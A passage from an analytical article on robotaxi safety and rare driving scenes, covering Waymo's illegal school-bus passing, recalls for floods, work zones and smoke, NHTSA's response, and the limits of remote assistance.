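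| How rare the scene is | One person driving 12,000 miles a year | 4,000 robotaxis | 20,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | Every 83 years | Every 2 days | Every 9 hours |
| Once per 10 million miles | Every 830 years | Every 18 days | Every 4 days |
| Once per 100 million miles | Every 8,300 years | Every 6 months | Every 5 weeks |

Most people will never come across a scene that occurs once per million miles, but Waymo's fleet would meet about 50 a quarter. If the cars mishandled 10% of them, there would be 5 incidents a quarter now and 25 with 20,000 cars. The risk to each passenger per mile would be the same, but to keep the number of incidents at 5, Waymo would have to cut the share it mishandles from 10% to 2%.

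### The school buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars had long had software to keep them from getting in the way of buses. In August 2025 the company released an update that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September it had deployed the update widely. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now conclude that it was holding the bus up, and drive on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out. This is Waymo's own explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA, is the US road-safety regulator, and manufacturers file their recall reports with it.)

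NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. The agency thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The first known case occurred on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles, close to the rate in the first row of the table. The cars must have passed buses illegally more often than that, because some cases, including the first, led to no citation.

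Waymo installed a fix in all its driverless cars between November 5 and November 17. Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. In one case, according to the district's letter, quoted in Government Technology, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at those times. Waymo declined. It believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these encounters, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On December 10, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

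The violations continued, and the district's count had reached 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the new cases. On the morning of January 12, a Waymo car with nobody in it came towards a school bus that was picking up students. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

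Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. Waymo's claim to do better than human drivers could therefore be true even though its car broke the law.

The school district had also tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses, but Wired reported in March 2026 that this hadn't worked. Koopman cites the article as evidence that training on a known edge case can fail to fix it. Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

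In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had fixed the fault. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

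That is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because schools were closed for much of the summer and a car can pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing a citation. To judge the fix, an outsider would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had encountered since March and what the cars did each time.

### Why did the fix not work?

More recordings of school buses might not have prevented either of the two failures whose causes are documented. In the fault that led to the recall, the car had already begun to yield to the bus, but then misjudged what the bus needed and gave too much weight to getting out of its way. On January 12, the car detected a possible school bus with active signals, but a person told it that it wasn't one.

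No one has publicly established what caused the other violations after November 2025. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is to blame, and suggests that engineers may struggle to work out which training data will change a bad behaviour once such a system has learned it. This is plausible, but Waymo described the original fault as a conflict between two features, which is a different problem. The recordings made with the district's help might also have been too few, or too unlike a busy street with children on it. Or the training might have helped the cars recognise buses, while the remaining violations had another cause. All of these are guesses until Waymo or NHTSA publishes what the cars detected and why they moved.

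The case is still a serious problem for any plan to handle the long tail by finding scenes and fixing them one at a time. School buses run every school day, the law states the rule, and the school district was willing to help. The developer knew about the scene and had good access to examples, but its first repair did not end the violations. In his heavy-tail calculation, Koopman generously assumed that every repair works.

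The original fault also appeared in a fleet that had already driven more than 100 million miles. Waymo says the behaviour occurred only after the August update, so the earlier driving did not reveal it. This case fits Chambers's warning about software updates.

### Floods, closed freeways, smoke and fireworks

Other recalls in 2026 involved different parts of the driving system. Perception fails when the car doesn't detect something that matters. Interpretation fails when the car detects it but misjudges what it means, and planning fails when the car understands the scene but chooses a bad action. The table uses these categories to classify the problems that the companies and news outlets have described. The companies left the cause field on the recall form blank, so the last column is based on their descriptions of each defect.

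| Case | What the cars did | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April | Slowed for the water but drove on | Planning, and perhaps interpretation |
| Closed freeway ramps in Phoenix, April | Drove past the closure signs | Perception or interpretation |
| Closed freeway lanes near San Francisco, May | Drove between the cones | Planning, recognition of the work zone, or both |
| Smoke at a fire, June | Entered the fire scene | Perception |
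| San Francisco fireworks, July 4 | Blocked junctions and drove over fireworks | Not established |

The clearest example of a car detecting a danger and driving on occurred on April 20, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at a lower speed. Training its detector on more floods might not have helped, unless the car was also uncertain about the water's depth.

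Waymo restricted its operational design domain (ODD) the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, while it worked on a permanent fix. This is reasonable when the software can't yet handle a scene, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests that the first restrictions weren't enough.

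Two rounds of repairs have not solved Waymo's problem with freeway work zones. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks on April 11, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the work zone, prioritising avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated its software in June and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

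On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

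Fifteen of these sixteen entries into closed ramps and lanes happened on three dates. Robotaxis run the same software, often with the same map, so if one fails to recognize a closure, the next six can fail too. A road crew could therefore face several cars in one night. But once the company learns of the first mistake, it may be able to prevent more by warning the whole fleet quickly. The table of encounters doesn't account for this clustering, because it is based on the assumption that a fleet meets rare scenes one at a time, as separate drivers would.

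The smoke case is closest to a pure failure of perception. On June 20, an empty car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene not marked with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. No one was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars on public roads and prepared an update to improve smoke detection.

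There is no comparable official account of what happened in San Francisco on July 4. More than 100,000 people went to the waterfront to see the fireworks, and as they headed home, Waymo's cars blocked junctions, leaving some people stuck for over three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire, according to Entrepreneur, which cites the New York Times. The cars might have failed to detect the fireworks, mistaken them for harmless litter, or had no room to go around them. The blocked junctions are a different problem, because stopping whenever it is unsure can be safe for a single car but can bring a crowded street to a halt when dozens of cars do it.

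Fireworks rarely burn in the road, but the crowd was predictable. Waymo could have planned months ahead to keep its cars out of the area that evening, much as it kept them away from roads that might flood.

### Are emergency scenes edge cases?

Waymo calls such moments "edge cases", according to Entrepreneur. NHTSA (2026) objected to that label for emergency scenes in a July 8 letter to developers of driverless systems. The regulator said it had found a clear pattern of cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and that failing to handle them is a "functional insufficiency", a term ISO 21448 uses for a weakness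 in a system whose parts are all working as designed.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as rare. If a car comes across an emergency scene once every 100,000 miles, a human driver might see one every eight years, while Waymo's fleet would see about 500 a quarter, or more than five a day. Morrison is right to treat emergency scenes as routine work for a company of that size.

How rare a scene appears also depends on how narrowly the company defines it. Zoox says the June fire is the only event of its kind its cars have encountered. That may be true of unmarked fire scenes hidden by heavy smoke, but it is weak evidence that emergency scenes in general are rare. Zoox's fleet is also small. If its cars drive as far as Waymo's, 105 of them cover about 1.3 million miles a quarter, so they would encounter a scene that occurs once per million miles only about once a quarter.

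Koopman's definition depends only on the training data, so the argument about frequency does not affect it. By that definition, the companies could be using the term correctly, but they would be admitting a gap in their data, which would not excuse the incident.

The letter named no company and said that NHTSA would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The companies' public replies have mostly been about particular incidents. Waymo said that the freeway roadworks encounters in November caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). California's DMV had imposed its ban because Waymo's cars kept entering roadworks after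 the company had taken corrective action. With so few events, the absence of injuries is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, especially when people are working on foot behind the cones.

Morrison said human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines and even jail. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted it was unclear how NHTSA would penalise a company for the same thing. The agency can investigate defects and press for recalls, but there is no federal standard yet for how well an automated car has to drive.

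NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, that it has started work on national competency standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Later in July it said that it was speeding up the standards, according to Streetsblog. It aims to finish them before President Trump's current term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. NHTSA has also been loosening other rules. It gave Zoox a two-year exemption from some vehicle standards, starting on July 31, three weeks after the letter (NHTSA, 2026).

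A competency standard for rare scenes will be hard to write. US law requires vehicle standards to be objective, which in practice means that different testers should get the same result. A test with a parked fire engine, flashing lights and a row of cones could meet that requirement. But developers would know which scene to prepare for, so a car could pass and still drive into a fire scene without cones.

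### Remote assistance

Companies already use people as a fallback for scenes that their data didn't cover. Under the industry definition that the NTSB cites, a remote assistant gives a driverless car information or advice but doesn't steer it. In the school-bus case, the agent only had to answer yes or no. Zoox's staff can apparently do more. According to the company's recall report, a "teleguidance tactician" guided the car as it backed out of the fire scene.

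Koopman criticizes company executives for describing remote assistance as optional advice, like phoning a friend. He thinks robotaxis couldn't operate in most places without it, and that remote staff share responsibility for safety. The January 12 incident supports his view, because the car had stopped correctly and then moved off after the agent's answer, which made that answer part of the driving.

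He gives four conditions for remote assistance to work:

1. **The car has to know when to ask.** Machine-learning systems tend to be too confident in scenes they weren't trained on. The Zoox car didn't detect the smoke, so it had no reason to ask about it.
2. **The person has to understand the scene.** That may mean watching what happened before the request. An agent who sees a pedestrian on the ground needs to know whether the pedestrian tripped or the car hit them.
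3. **The person needs enough time and control to solve the problem.** Working out what is going on can take tens of seconds, and company rules may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. **Dangerous mistakes by remote staff have to be rare enough.** If an agent says that a red light is green, Koopman argues, the car can't reasonably be expected to notice in time. Companies therefore need to train, qualify and monitor their staff.

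The first condition probably matters most. If the car asks for help in a share *a* of unfamiliar scenes, staff give a wrong answer in a share *e* of those, and the car mishandles every unfamiliar scene in which it doesn't ask, then

share mishandled = (1 − a) + a × e

With a = 90% and e = 2%, the car mishandles 11.8% of unfamiliar scenes. Halving the staff's mistakes lowers this only to 10.9%, whereas halving the number of scenes in which the car fails to ask for help lowers it to 6.9%. The formula overstates the failures, since many cars that don't ask will cope anyway, but it shows why better-trained staff can't make up for a car that doesn't detect when it needs help.

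Time is the main obstacle to remote help on freeways. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 580 metres in the 20 seconds that a remote agent might need to understand a picture of cones and flashing lights. A person could help after the car has slowed or stopped, and Waymo's June recall partly relied on this. Its new software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a work zone, and Waymo also expanded what remote staff can do once a car has entered one. Neither measure helps if the car doesn't detect the work zone.

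Koopman may be too quick to assume that the car can do nothing about mistakes by remote agents. A misread traffic light leaves little time for a second person to check, but a car that has stopped for a school bus can wait. Waymo could require two agents to agree before the car passes a vehicle that it suspects is a school bus, or keep the car stopped while it detects a stop arm. This would cause some delay behind buses that had finished loading. As a more general safeguard, Streetsblog proposes that regulators know which actions a remote agent can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority.

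Koopman also asks whether companies have enough staff for a day when many cars need help at once. If each of 4,000 cars asked a question every two hours and each answer took a minute, about 33 people would be busy at any moment, so a team of 40 could usually keep up. If a power cut then turned off the traffic lights and 1,000 cars asked at once, the last car would wait about 25 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. CBS News reported that Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco.
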